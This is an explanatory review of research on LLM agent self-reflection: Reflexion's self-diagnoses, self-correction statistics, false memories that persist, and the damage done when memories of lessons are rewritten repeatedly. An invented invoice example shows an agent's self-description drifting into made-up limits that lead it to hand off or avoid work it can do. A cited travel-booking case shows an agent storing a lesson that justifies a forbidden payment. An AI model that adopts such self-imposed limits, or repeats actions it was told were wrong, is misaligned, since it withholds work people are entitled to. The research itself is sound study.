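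Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same 100 HotpotQA questions without letting it search. When the program used the correct answers to decide when to stop, accuracy rose from 49% to 59%. When the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 43% after two rounds. On school mathematics problems, it fell from 95.5% to 89%. The researchers conclude that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

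In Reflexion's defense, Shinn and colleagues designed it to use feedback. They describe it as turning a signal from the environment into useful text, and they disclose that they graded the HotpotQA answers between trials. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend outside feedback where it is available, and give running code against tests as a good example.

Whether an agent would get such a signal in real use depends on the task. A household agent can see whether the lamp came on, and a programming agent can run its code, but someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer. The objection therefore weakens the HotpotQA results a good deal and the programming results much less.

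Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of reflection and testing separately on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, because the agent could not tell when its program was already right and made harmful edits. With tests but no reflection it still solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. To improve, the agent seems to have needed both a signal that something was wrong and a written account of the error, although each 8-point difference is only four problems.

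### When self-critique helps newer models

Without outside feedback, a second look can repair wrong answers or spoil right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects in 29 openly available models. If A is the share of answers that were right at first, R the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

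change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

Llama-3.1-8B first answered 17.4% of mathematics problems correctly. When it revised its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and spoiled 19.1% of the right ones, raising its score by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B started at about 89% on yes-or-no reading questions. It also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but its score fell by 1.1 points because it had many more right answers to spoil. As models improve, unprompted revision becomes less likely to help unless they also spoil a smaller share of their right answers.

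H is low when the model can check an answer step by step. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On general reasoning and knowledge questions, models changed up to 13% of all answers from right to wrong. Gemini Pro, the strongest model tested, gained only slightly more than one percentage point on those questions.

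Asking a model where it went wrong can make it correct fewer of its errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a Claude model corrected 29.1% of its errors when it simply tried again, but only 12.8% when the prompt included its own guess at the location of the error. GPT-3.5 also did worse with its guess included. The accuracy of the guess probably matters a great deal. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that restarted their reasoning from a point before the first error were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer as those that restarted after it. Larger models located their errors more precisely.

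Agents that do get outside feedback might do just as well by trying again without a written diagnosis. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave three recent lightweight models up to six attempts at web tasks, with and without Reflexion. Reflexion beat plain retrying in four of six combinations of model and test and lost in the other two. On WebShop, where the original Reflexion agent had made no progress, it raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%.

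Bai and colleagues also reran two of the original tests with GPT-4o-mini. Reflexion solved 76.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 74.6% for plain retrying, and 49% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 50%. Shinn and colleagues had reported that their baseline agents never solved a HotpotQA question after failing it once. In the rerun, agents that simply retried solved 14 questions they had failed at first. Much of the apparent gain from written diagnoses may therefore come from having another attempt.

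The best ALFWorld result, 81.3%, came from hiding the agent's stored reflections in a random quarter of the later trials. The differences in final scores are small enough to be due to chance, but hiding reflections could plausibly help. A diagnosis leads the agent to base its next attempt on one explanation of the failure, and if that explanation is wrong, the agent would do better to start afresh. In one WebShop case, an agent with a reflection in its prompt failed all six trials, while the agent without one chose a different product and succeeded on its second trial.

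*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) found the same problem in small programming models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters eventually solved 74.9% of problems if it simply tried again after a failure, but 68.8% if it saw its failed program and the test results and wrote a reflection. Models that saw their failed program often reproduced it almost word for word. Reflection's disadvantage shrank as the models' first attempts got better, and at 7 billion parameters the two methods did equally well, though reflection used 2.5 times as much text.

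Evidence from the strongest models is scarce but more favourable. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) used GPT-6.1-Sol to control a simulated robot, and told the reflecting model whether each attempt had succeeded. On the 17 tasks where the robot had succeeded less than 80% of the time, that model's advice turned more failures into successes than the reverse. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, found that Reflexion helped only marginally when an agent had to control several devices at once, but showed some promise when it had to respond to a failure such as a power cut.

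None of these comparisons measures whether the diagnoses were true. The agent with the lamp succeeded despite a wrong diagnosis, and later work on Reflexion found false diagnoses that stayed in memory and misled the agent over repeated trials.

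## False diagnoses that persist in Reflexion's memory

Shinn and colleagues published their experiment logs along with their code, so anyone can read what the agents wrote after each failure. In May 2026, Dixit, Kamal and Oates used these logs to check whether the agents' diagnoses were right. They report in *Honest Lying* that some agents misunderstood the task itself, stored the misunderstanding as a confident reflection, and kept acting on it trial after trial. Each reset gave the agent the correct task again, but the false reflections continued.

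Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation. Neurologists use "confabulation" for false memories that a patient reports sincerely. Here it means a false statement that an agent writes into memory while reflecting and acts on again despite contrary evidence. The Reflexion agents were given the correct task on every trial, whereas the agent in Du's example of a self-reinforcing error avoided a software call and so never saw the evidence against its belief.

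### How a false note outlasts a short memory

A false diagnosis can persist for more than a few trials, even though Reflexion puts at most three diagnoses in the prompt, because the model reads the old diagnoses while writing a new one and may repeat them. In the program for household tasks that Shinn and colleagues released, the last three reflections go into the prompt for the next attempt and also into the prompt for the next reflection, under the heading "Plans from past attempts".

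Suppose the agent writes a false note after trial 1. When it fails trials 2, 3 and 4, the model writes each new note with the first one in its prompt, and may well repeat the mistake. If it does so each time, notes 2 to 4 still contain the error in trial 5, after the first note has dropped out of the prompt. The code doesn't check for misleading notes or remove them, so they stay in the prompt until newer notes replace them.

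### Measuring confabulation and repetition

To spot false reflections in the logs without judging every sentence by hand, Dixit and colleagues check whether each reflection names the task's target object. If the task is about a mug and the reflection never mentions one, they count it as confabulated.

They also introduced the Reflection Repetition Rate, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an agent keeps relying on the same reflective content. A simplified count on an invented memory illustrates this rate. The agent has failed five times to wash a plate and put it on a shelf.

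| Trial | Reflection | Names the plate? | Repeats an earlier diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I should have checked the fridge for the apple." | No | Nothing to repeat yet |
| 2 | "I should have gone to the fridge first to get the apple." | No | Yes |
| 3 | "I should have heated the apple before putting it down." | No | No |
| 4 | "I should have checked the fridge for the apple." | No | Yes |
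| 5 | "I found the plate but never washed it." | Yes | No |

Four of the five reflections leave out the plate, so the object test counts four confabulations. Two of the four reflections that had an earlier one to repeat did so, which gives a repetition rate of 0.50. That count allows rewording, and a word-for-word comparison would miss the repeat in trial 2 and give 0.25.

An agent's operator could monitor its repetition rate from the log alone, without knowing the right diagnosis. But true statements can repeat too. If the agent correctly noted five times in a row that it had forgotten to wash the plate, its rate would be 1.00.

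### Sixteen frozen environments

The household logs covered 50 environments, each a simulated room with its own task. Dixit and colleagues used the repetition rate to identify 16 of them as "frozen", meaning the agent was stuck on the same reflections. Those 16 environments had an average rate of 0.64, and none of their 121 reflections named the correct target object.

In one frozen environment the task was about a mug, but the agent wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave. It is unclear where the tomato came from. Shinn and colleagues put two sample trajectories in the agent's prompt, and a weak model might have confused one of them with its own task. Once the tomato was in memory, the model could copy it from earlier reflections.

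In another case, involving a desk lamp, the agent was wrong about location. The mug-and-lamp trajectory that Shinn and colleagues printed shows how easily this can happen. The agent was at desk 1, beside the lamp, when it gave the command to go to desk 1. The simulation returned "Nothing happens", presumably because the agent was already there. The agent then left for desk 2, and when it later tried to use the lamp from the wrong desk, it got the same message, again without a reason.

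The frozen environments took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the others. This gap doesn't establish that false reflections slowed the agent down, because hard tasks also take more trials. Each failed trial adds another reflection, which gives the model more chances to repeat itself.

It is also surprising that a third of the environments were stuck, since Shinn and colleagues reported solving 130 of 134 household tasks. The logs may come from a different run. The repository includes results that are not in the paper, and Dixit and colleagues identify the model in the logs as gpt-3.5-turbo, whereas Shinn and colleagues name GPT-3 for the household tasks.

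The repetition figures do not extend to question answering. *Honest Lying* lists a HotpotQA number in a column headed "Avg RRR", but the paper's text describes the same number as a correction rate, so it is not comparable with the 0.64 for household tasks.

### What happened when the researchers removed the memory

A false reflection might cause an agent to fail, or the agent might fail for some other reason and then explain the failure incorrectly. To distinguish these possibilities, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 frozen environments with no stored reflections.

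Without its memory, the agent succeeded on its first trial in two of the 16 environments, where it had needed seven and eight trials with memory. These are the clearest cases of harm from memory. The other 14 environments stayed unsolved.

The reflections were therefore wrong in all 16 environments by the researchers' test, but only two show evidence that the reflections held the agent back. In the other 14, the agent seems to have lacked the ability to do the task, or at least to do it with such sparse feedback. Reflexion requires the model to write a diagnosis after every failure, even when it cannot tell from the trajectory why it failed.

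Dixit and colleagues conclude that a memory of confident, wrong beliefs is worse than no memory for the tasks those beliefs affect. Their test supports this for two tasks and found no difference in whether the agent succeeded on the other 14. They acknowledge that the sample is small, and an agent can also succeed on a fresh attempt by luck.

### Does more detailed feedback help?

The household agent learned only that an attempt had failed, plus whatever it could infer from replies such as "Nothing happens". A programming agent can get more specific feedback. Suppose it has to write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, but its function adds up all the numbers. A unit test can show that the function returned 7 for the list 1, 2, 4 when it should have returned 6, which points fairly directly to the mistake.

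Dixit and colleagues also found frozen reflections in programming, in 4 of 23 HumanEval problems (17%, compared with 32% of the household environments). The programming agents gave diagnoses that were vague or blamed the wrong thing, but they did not invent a different task as the household agents had. Their average repetition rate, 0.59, was close to that of the household agents. Although the programming agents had more detailed feedback, none of their original reflections mentioned the specific error from the failed test.

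The lower share of frozen problems is weak evidence that more detailed feedback helps. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance, and writing a short function differs from searching a room in many ways besides the feedback.

*Seq@K* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it varies the feedback while keeping the tasks the same. It compares models that get feedback between successive attempts with models that make the same number of independent attempts. On one benchmark, where a rubric lists the criteria an answer has to meet, telling the model only that it had failed repaired about as many unmet criteria as independent retries did. The same was true of written critiques by a model that had not seen the rubric, while critiques based on the rubric repaired many more. A Reflexion agent that diagnoses itself knowing only that it failed is in much the same position as the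 critic without the rubric.

Stronger models can gain more from pass/fail feedback alone, at least in programming. Over five attempts, this feedback changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points compared with independent attempts. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores by 17 to 26 points on two programming benchmarks. *Seq@K* attributes this to Sonnet's ability to work out why its code had failed. On the benchmark with the rubric, where models could not find what was missing by running code, the average gain across six models was one point.

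### Tying the reflection to the failed step

Dixit and colleagues tried two ways of grounding reflections, that is, tying them to what the log contains. In one, the model had to quote the step that had failed as part of its diagnosis. The other took the search for failures away from the model and gave it to an ordinary program, which works as follows:

1. The program copies the line that states the task from the trajectory.
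2. It searches the trajectory for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and for identical actions repeated in a loop.
3. It lists each of these failures in the reflection prompt, with the action and the simulation's reply.
4. The model explains each failure in one sentence, under the instruction "do not invent your own interpretation", and then writes a new plan that names exact objects and locations.

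The prompt also includes the full trajectory and the agent's earlier plans. The program first removes the analysis from those plans, leaving only the actions.

With this prompt, the share of reflections that named the correct object rose from 0% to 86%, and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 frozen environments, one more than it had solved with no memory. It failed the other 13, which all involved picking up an object, however good its reflections were. Like quoting the failed step, the prompt prevented confabulation on tasks the agent could do but didn't help it solve the hard ones.

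The rise to 86% is also weaker evidence of better diagnoses than it seems. The new prompt restates the task near the top and tells the model to name exact objects, so a model could pass the object test by copying a word. The experiment does not separate the effect of restating the task from the effect of listing the failures, so it does not show whether the list improved the diagnoses. This hardly matters in practice, since restating the task is very easy.

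The list could not have helped an agent that was looking for the wrong object. If the agent searches for a tomato and finds one, the simulation responds normally to each command, so the program has no failed action to extract. Only the restated task could alert the model to the mistake. Even when the program extracts a failure, the model still has to supply the reason. In the desk-lamp trajectory, the program would have listed two failed attempts to use the lamp, and the model could still have concluded that the lamp was broken.

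For the four frozen programming problems, the extracted failures came from the unit tests:

| HumanEval problem | Solved, original to new prompt | Repetition rate, original to new prompt | New reflections that mention the test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | No to no | 0.50 to 0.75 | 9 of 9 |
| 77 | Yes to no | 0.50 to 1.00 | 9 of 9 |
| 84 | No to yes | 0.75 to 0.00 | 0 of 0 |
| 87 | Yes to yes | 0.62 to 0.00 | 0 of 0 |

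The agent solved two of the four problems with each prompt. With the new prompt, it solved problem 84, which it had failed before, but failed problem 77, which it had solved. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but the entries "0 of 0" suggest that the agent wrote no reflections on problems 84 and 87 in the new run, probably because its first program was already correct. If so, the new prompt didn't contribute to either success. On the other two problems, all 18 reflections mentioned the test error, but the repetition rate rose and the agent failed both.

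Problems 32 and 77 are therefore evidence against the researchers' view that the detail of the feedback is the main bottleneck. The agent received a specific error message and included it in every reflection but still did not fix the program.

### A newer model names the right object and still fails

Almost all of this evidence comes from gpt-3.5-turbo. Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen household environments with gpt-4o-mini, a somewhat newer small model, using the ordinary Reflexion prompt. All 142 of gpt-4o-mini's reflections named the correct object.

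| Agent in the 16 frozen environments | Reflections naming the object | Repetition rate | Environments solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, ordinary reflections | 0% | 0.64 | 0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no memory | None written | None | 2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, failures extracted by program | 86% | 0.10 | 3 |
| gpt-4o-mini, ordinary reflections | 100% | 0.53 | 2 |

(The 0 in the top row is the paper's figure, though it fits badly with the two environments that reportedly took seven and eight trials with memory.)

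Across these runs, naming the right object had little relation to finishing the task. Repetition alone is also a poor sign of confusion about the task, because gpt-4o-mini repeated itself nearly as much as the old model while naming the right object every time.

The agent had new problems, however. It wrote its reflections as numbered lists of advice, such as to clarify the task requirements and verify the command syntax. In one environment, it then issued lines of planning text as if they were commands, and the simulation returned "Nothing happens" at every step for nine consecutive trials. In another environment, when its prompt included the failures extracted by a program, it wrote "check shelf 1 for book", although the simulation accepts only commands like "go to shelf 1". It kept issuing invalid commands for 47 steps.

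Dixit and colleagues class both as further types of confabulation and suggest that one type replaces another in stronger models. This uses the term too broadly, because advice to verify the command syntax is not a false belief, and here it would have been good advice. The agent failed because text in its memory affected the form of its commands. Putting reflections into a prompt carries this risk, and checking whether the reflections are true would not detect it.

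Nobody has yet run this analysis on a frontier model. Current systems probably rarely confuse a mug with a tomato, because gpt-4o-mini had already stopped making such mistakes. They are more likely to give a plausible but wrong explanation of a failure, which the object test cannot detect.

### Stricter definitions and outside review

The object test errs in both directions. Shinn and colleagues' example reflection about the mug and the desk lamp would pass because it names both objects, even though it wrongly attributes the failure to the order of the search. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A reflection can also be true without naming the object, such as "I should have opened every drawer before moving on." Such reflections are unlikely to explain 121 omissions out of 121, but they could inflate the count in a less extreme log.

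*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) defines a related failure, the "Self-Confirmation Trap", more narrowly. The task's rules or the environment's feedback must establish that an action was wrong, and the agent's stored lesson must recommend or justify that action. In the paper's example, a travel-booking agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took its steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again with a travel certificate.

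Under this definition, a note about a tomato counts only if the agent had pursued a tomato and the note's advice was to continue. If the agent had searched for the mug and the tomato appeared only in the reflection, the error would be new and wouldn't count. The stricter test takes more work because someone has to compare each lesson with both the rules and the trajectory, but it would catch bad advice in a lesson that mentions all the right objects.

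*Beyond Self-Reflection* addresses the problem by stopping the agent from writing directly to its own memory. Different agents attempt the task, a third party draws the lesson from their attempts, and reviewers must approve it unanimously before the system stores it. Dixit and colleagues also call for checks before storage, and for agents that can recognise when to write nothing.

Such checks would matter more in agents that share lessons between tasks. Reflexion keeps separate notes for each household environment, so the false note about the tomato could affect only one of them. ExpeL, another agent, extracts general rules from its attempts and applies them to every later task. Dixit and colleagues argue that a false rule would become entrenched after two votes of agreement and then do harm in all of those tasks, though they did not test this.

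Reviewers also need something to check a lesson against. In the *Seq@K* experiments, critics without the rubric helped no more than another attempt would have. A reviewer could reject the lesson about the tomato by reading the task, and the one about the travel certificate by reading the booking rules. A reviewer that has only a trajectory full of "Nothing happens" may find a wrong explanation as convincing as the agent did.

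## Repeated rewriting of lessons: experiments of 2026

Reflexion's notes are useless once a task ends. An agent that is supposed to improve over months has to carry lessons from one task to the next. When a new record comes in, the program can add a new lesson and leave the old ones alone, or it can have the model rewrite the old ones in light of the new record. Many recent systems rewrite, on the assumption that this does no harm. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* and found that memories often improved for a while and then got worse.

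The lessons in these experiments were about tasks, such as how to shop on a website or solve a puzzle. None described an agent's character, values or limits, so the results apply to self-descriptions only by analogy.

### Lesson lists, workflows and playbooks

Luo and colleagues distinguish reflection on a single run, which corrects the errors in that run, from abstraction across runs, which looks for what many runs have in common. In *ExpeL* (2023), an early example of abstraction across runs, the agent draws general insights from a set of training tasks.

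*Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) stores workflows, which are templates for sequences of actions. A workflow for an online shop might be to open the best search result, select the required colour and size, and click "Buy Now". *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) points out that such a library stays compact because it grows with the variety of workflows, not the number of runs. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) keeps a single document of advice that the model rewrites after every task.

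*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a method, ACE, that keeps a "playbook", a list of short items under headings such as common mistakes. In the version that Zhang and colleagues ran, one model call proposes items after each run, another decides which to add or change, and a program merges items with similar meanings. The 2025 paper reports that when a model had to rewrite all its accumulated text at every step, it tended to compress the text into a much shorter and less informative summary. ACE makes small changes to avoid this problem, which the paper calls context collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that memories could still get worse under these small updates.

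### One pass or a stream

Zhang and colleagues gave the model the same records in different ways:

- In one pass, the model reads all the records together and writes its lessons once.
- In one pass per task type, the model does this separately for each type of task, and the program joins the results.
- In a stream, the model reads a small batch of records, updates its lessons, and then reads the next batch with the updated lessons in its prompt.

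A deployed agent normally has to process its records as a stream, because they arrive over time. In a single pass, the model writes every lesson directly from the records, but in a stream of 400 records that arrive one at a time, it can rewrite the first lesson 399 times.

The researchers also built a test called ARC-AGI Stream. Each puzzle shows coloured shapes on a grid before and after a hidden rule changes them. The model sees ten examples and must write a program that applies the rule. Every rule combines one of six ways to choose shapes, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or mirroring. Because the researchers know from these rules which puzzles belong together, they can tell when a lesson mixes them up.

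On this test they also varied whether the model had to consolidate its records, meaning turn them into lessons. In the forced condition, it had to consolidate every round and could not keep the records. In the optional condition, it could keep, delete or consolidate each record. In a third condition, it could only keep or delete them. Many of the runs supplied correct solutions, so any false diagnoses in those runs did not come from poor feedback, as they did in Reflexion's household logs.

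### The nineteen puzzles

The study's best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through these puzzles ten times, with the correct solutions available, and updated its lessons after each puzzle. It then solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). With lessons written in one pass, it solved 18.

Zhang and colleagues mistakenly write in their abstract that GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of these puzzles. The body of the paper and its figure put the model's accuracy at about 53–54%, so it failed on about 46–47%. Both claims appear on Dylan Zhang's project page, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*.

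The paper reproduces the memory left after one such run. The 19 puzzles had covered all six ways of choosing shapes, but the memory held only one entry, an instruction to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle in which it only had to erase every object of one colour. The model followed the entry and wrote a program that produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. Without memory, the same model wrote a few lines of code that passed all ten. Zhao and colleagues had found that agents often did just as well when nonsense replaced their lessons, but in this case the model clearly used the lesson.

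But the drop from 100% is exaggerated. The researchers chose these 19 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 55.8% with streamed updates and 70.0% in the "batched" condition, which is apparently the single pass. The gap between the two methods shrank from 42 points to 14.

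They also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The 33 of 33 result is true by construction, but lucky selection can't explain why 11 puzzles went unsolved after one round. Even a puzzle that the model solves only 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of going unsolved in ten runs. The lessons seem to have made some puzzles almost impossible for the model to solve.

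The lessons also seem to have helped with other puzzles at first. After one round, the model no longer solved 11 of the 33 puzzles, but its average had barely changed, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Without memory, it had solved each of those 11 at least half the time, so it can't have averaged more than about 63% on the other 22. After ten rounds, the same calculation gives about 64% for the 20 puzzles that the model still solved, so the early benefit had disappeared too.

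### Rise and decline in other tests

Zhang and colleagues found a similar decline in WebShop, the simulated online store from the Reflexion experiments. They gave GPT-5.4-mini workflows built from past purchases and tested it on 50 new shopping tasks. Its success rate was 0.64 with workflows from 8 examples but 0.20 with workflows from 128, the same rate as with no memory. Performance did not fall in this way when they gave the agent the records themselves instead of workflows.

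In one set of eight shopping workflows, the researchers traced some of the harm to a single workflow. It included an instruction to look through more pages of results when the first ones did not match, and the agent kept clicking "Next" instead of buying anything. Removing only that workflow raised the success rate.

GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful runs of household tasks in ALFWorld. The much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times. An agent using Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original lessons and 22 with the final ones, compared with 19 without memory. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons began with advice to light up objects with the desk lamp, which was relevant to only eight of the 48 tasks. Two lessons were identical. Some of this decline may be due to the weakness of GPT-5-nano.

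That explanation doesn't apply to the next test, in which recent large models managed their own memory. The researchers used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let each model inspect, revise and delete entries. They tested the memory on 50 puzzles from ARC-AGI Stream.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Updates before best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
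| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its no-memory level, although Zhang and colleagues write in a caption that every model fell to its no-memory level or below. GPT-5.5 hardly gained from memory, since its best score was one puzzle above its starting score.

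Picking the best of several scores also makes a decline look larger, because some scores will be high by luck. The same problem affects the paper's comparison of seven memory systems, which subtracts each system's final score from its best one. The result can never be negative, so one system's decline of 0.6 points on WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5 is no evidence of damage. Other declines are too big to dismiss, such as ACE's 50-point drop from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. With Claude Sonnet 5, ACE dropped only 10 points on AppWorld.

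Accuracy fell by less than four points when the researchers padded the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The length of the prompt therefore does not explain the problem.

### Which part of an update does the damage

To find out why streaming hurts, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same 400 puzzles in the same order and restricted what it could do at each update. Without memory, the model's average accuracy was 38.6%.

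| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones in view | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The first and last figures are averages over ten runs, but the three in between have no error estimates, so their exact order is uncertain. Accuracy was lowest when the model could edit old lessons, and higher when it could delete but not edit them. Hiding the old lessons also helped, probably because the model otherwise copied their mistakes into new lessons, as it did with Reflexion's false notes. Even with old lessons hidden and safe from editing, the model did worse than with the records, so it must have lost some information the first time it wrote a lesson.

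Hiding old lessons isn't a practical remedy, because the model could no longer tell what it had already written. When it received eight puzzles at a time, duplicates accumulated until they exceeded the context window. Larger batches are easier to use. When the model consolidated 32 puzzles at a time instead of one, it reached 59.0%, apparently because it could better see which puzzles belonged together.

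Zhang's broader explanation, given on the project page, is that a rewritten lesson is a sample of plausible text, which the next update treats as fact. Surprising details, such as which colour or which container, are the most likely to drop out at each rewrite, so the memory drifts towards the model's typical version of a good lesson. If the same applies to self-descriptions, repeated rewriting would make an agent's account of itself more generic and less like its log. The explanation fits the entries in the paper, but the experiments do not test it directly.

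### Three causes, and what they could do to a self-description

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which lessons go wrong.

The model may group the wrong records together. Under forced consolidation, it often merged puzzles of different types. One lesson about shapes inside a frame also included an instruction to look for matching shapes outside the frame and mark the centre of each match. No puzzle had this rule, which combined parts of three types. The model could tell the types apart when it was free to keep records, but it needed 568 examples before its store covered all six types.

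A lesson may lose the conditions under which it applies. After a series of simulated science experiments, one memory contained the advice that a lighter, fire or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance. This is wrong for the many tasks that involve freezing. In another case, a small model rewrote its lesson about a single puzzle 50 times. The first version mentioned "max size", the property that mattered, while the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute".

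When the records are too similar, the lesson may fit them too closely. When the researchers repeatedly gave a model puzzles of one type, it continued to do well on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. On the household tasks, ACE produced a lesson about cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet that was already open. That lesson is little help with any other object or container.

In an invented example, an agent that processes invoices has one accurate statement about its own ability: "I misread totals on scanned invoices when the page is rotated."

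| Cause | What happens during rewriting | New statement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong grouping | The model merges the misread totals with a payment that failed during a bank outage | "I am bad at handling money." | The agent passes every payment to a colleague |
| Lost conditions | The model drops "scanned" and "rotated" to save space | "I am bad at reading invoices." | The agent avoids digital invoices that it reads perfectly well |
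| Overfitting | All the rotated pages in one month come from the same supplier | "I am bad at invoices from Harlow Ltd." | The agent distrusts Harlow's clean pages and trusts rotated pages from everyone else |

The original statement is useful because it tells the agent when to be careful. The first two rewrites would also be hard to correct, like any false "I cannot" statement.

It is not known whether this happens to real self-descriptions. The results may be worse than with task lessons, because a bad puzzle lesson lowers a measurable score and there is no such score for "I am bad at handling money". But if vague statements influence an agent less than recipes do, a self-description could become badly distorted without doing much harm.

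### Records as a baseline

If rewriting loses information, an alternative is to keep the records and let the model read them as needed. Zhang and colleagues argue that every system of lessons should have to beat this baseline. In ALFWorld results averaged over four repeats, most of the lessons performed far worse than the baseline.

| Memory given to GPT-5.4-mini | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|
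| None | 51.6% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1% |
| ACE | 75.3% |
| Records of all past runs | 91.1% |

The records in this comparison were a model's summaries of each run, not raw logs. The result therefore supports summarising runs one at a time over merging many runs into a general lesson. It doesn't show that an agent should avoid summaries altogether.

Records did not always produce the best results. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE and at most 70% with records. Qwen3.5-27B also did slightly better with a version of ACE that had access to correct solutions. The project page therefore overstates the results when it claims that an agent using only selected records matches or beats every system tested.

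When GPT-5.4 could choose what to store on ARC-AGI Stream, it filled its space for records and wrote few lessons. The researchers then tested each part of the memory separately. The model kept nearly all of its improvement with only the records, but never did better than with no memory when it had only the lessons. Letting the model choose was not reliably better than forcing it to consolidate. Over ten runs, the model scored higher with the choice when puzzles arrived one at a time (49.0% vs. 43.2%), but lower when they arrived in batches of eight (39.8% vs. 47.8%) or 32 (55.4% vs. 59.0%).

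An agent could also answer questions about itself from records, as Isabella did in Smallville with a few well-chosen memories. But a log grows as long as the agent runs, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of abstraction.

### Consolidation that helps

Lessons drawn from an agent's own runs can be useful. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM has built into its products. The model writes one to three short lessons after each run. A program then groups similar lessons, and the model merges two of them only if following one amounts to following the other. Any lesson the model overlooks goes into the final set unchanged.

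On AppWorld, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of 168 tasks without memory. Its own training runs yielded 290 lessons, which the system merged into 191 guidelines. With all 191 in the prompt, the model completed 89.3%, a gain of 16 tasks. An earlier version of the system had compressed the lessons into 12 rules, which raised the score only to 82.7%. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that much of the value lay in the 144 guidelines drawn from a single lesson each, which a summariser tends to discard.

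These results fit the findings of Zhang and colleagues better than they might seem to. The IBM system worked from a fixed set of runs instead of repeatedly rewriting its guidelines as new records came in, so it resembles the single pass more than the stream. Its merging rule also guards against wrong grouping and lost conditions. But Jayaram and colleagues did not compare their guidelines with plain records, so an agent that only reread its past runs might have done as well.

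They also ran ACE on the same benchmark, where it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 72.0% to 80.4%. The starting score was lower because ACE used a different agent program. ACE can therefore help on AppWorld, even though Zhang and colleagues saw it lose 50 points there with another model.

Weaker models may need fewer guidelines. The model gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, and 55.4% with about 29 that the program selected for each task. Jayaram and colleagues infer that the right amount of memory depends on the model. Their evidence is fairly thin. The selection beat the full set by seven tasks, and the researchers treat differences under about five as noise. They also compared the settings on the same tasks used for the final scores, which favours settings that did well by chance. Gemma-4-31B, which was also weaker than DeepSeek,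 gained almost nothing from its guidelines.

Checking each update may make repeated rewriting safer. *TrustMem* (2026) trains a model to update its memory, using a second model to check that each update includes the important new information, leaves valid old entries intact and adds nothing without support. This reduced omissions by 40.1%, corrupted entries by 79.1% and invented content by 50.0%, each compared with the best competing system for that type of error. The second model receives the new input along with the change, so it can compare what the agent wrote with the evidence.

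### What a support count measures

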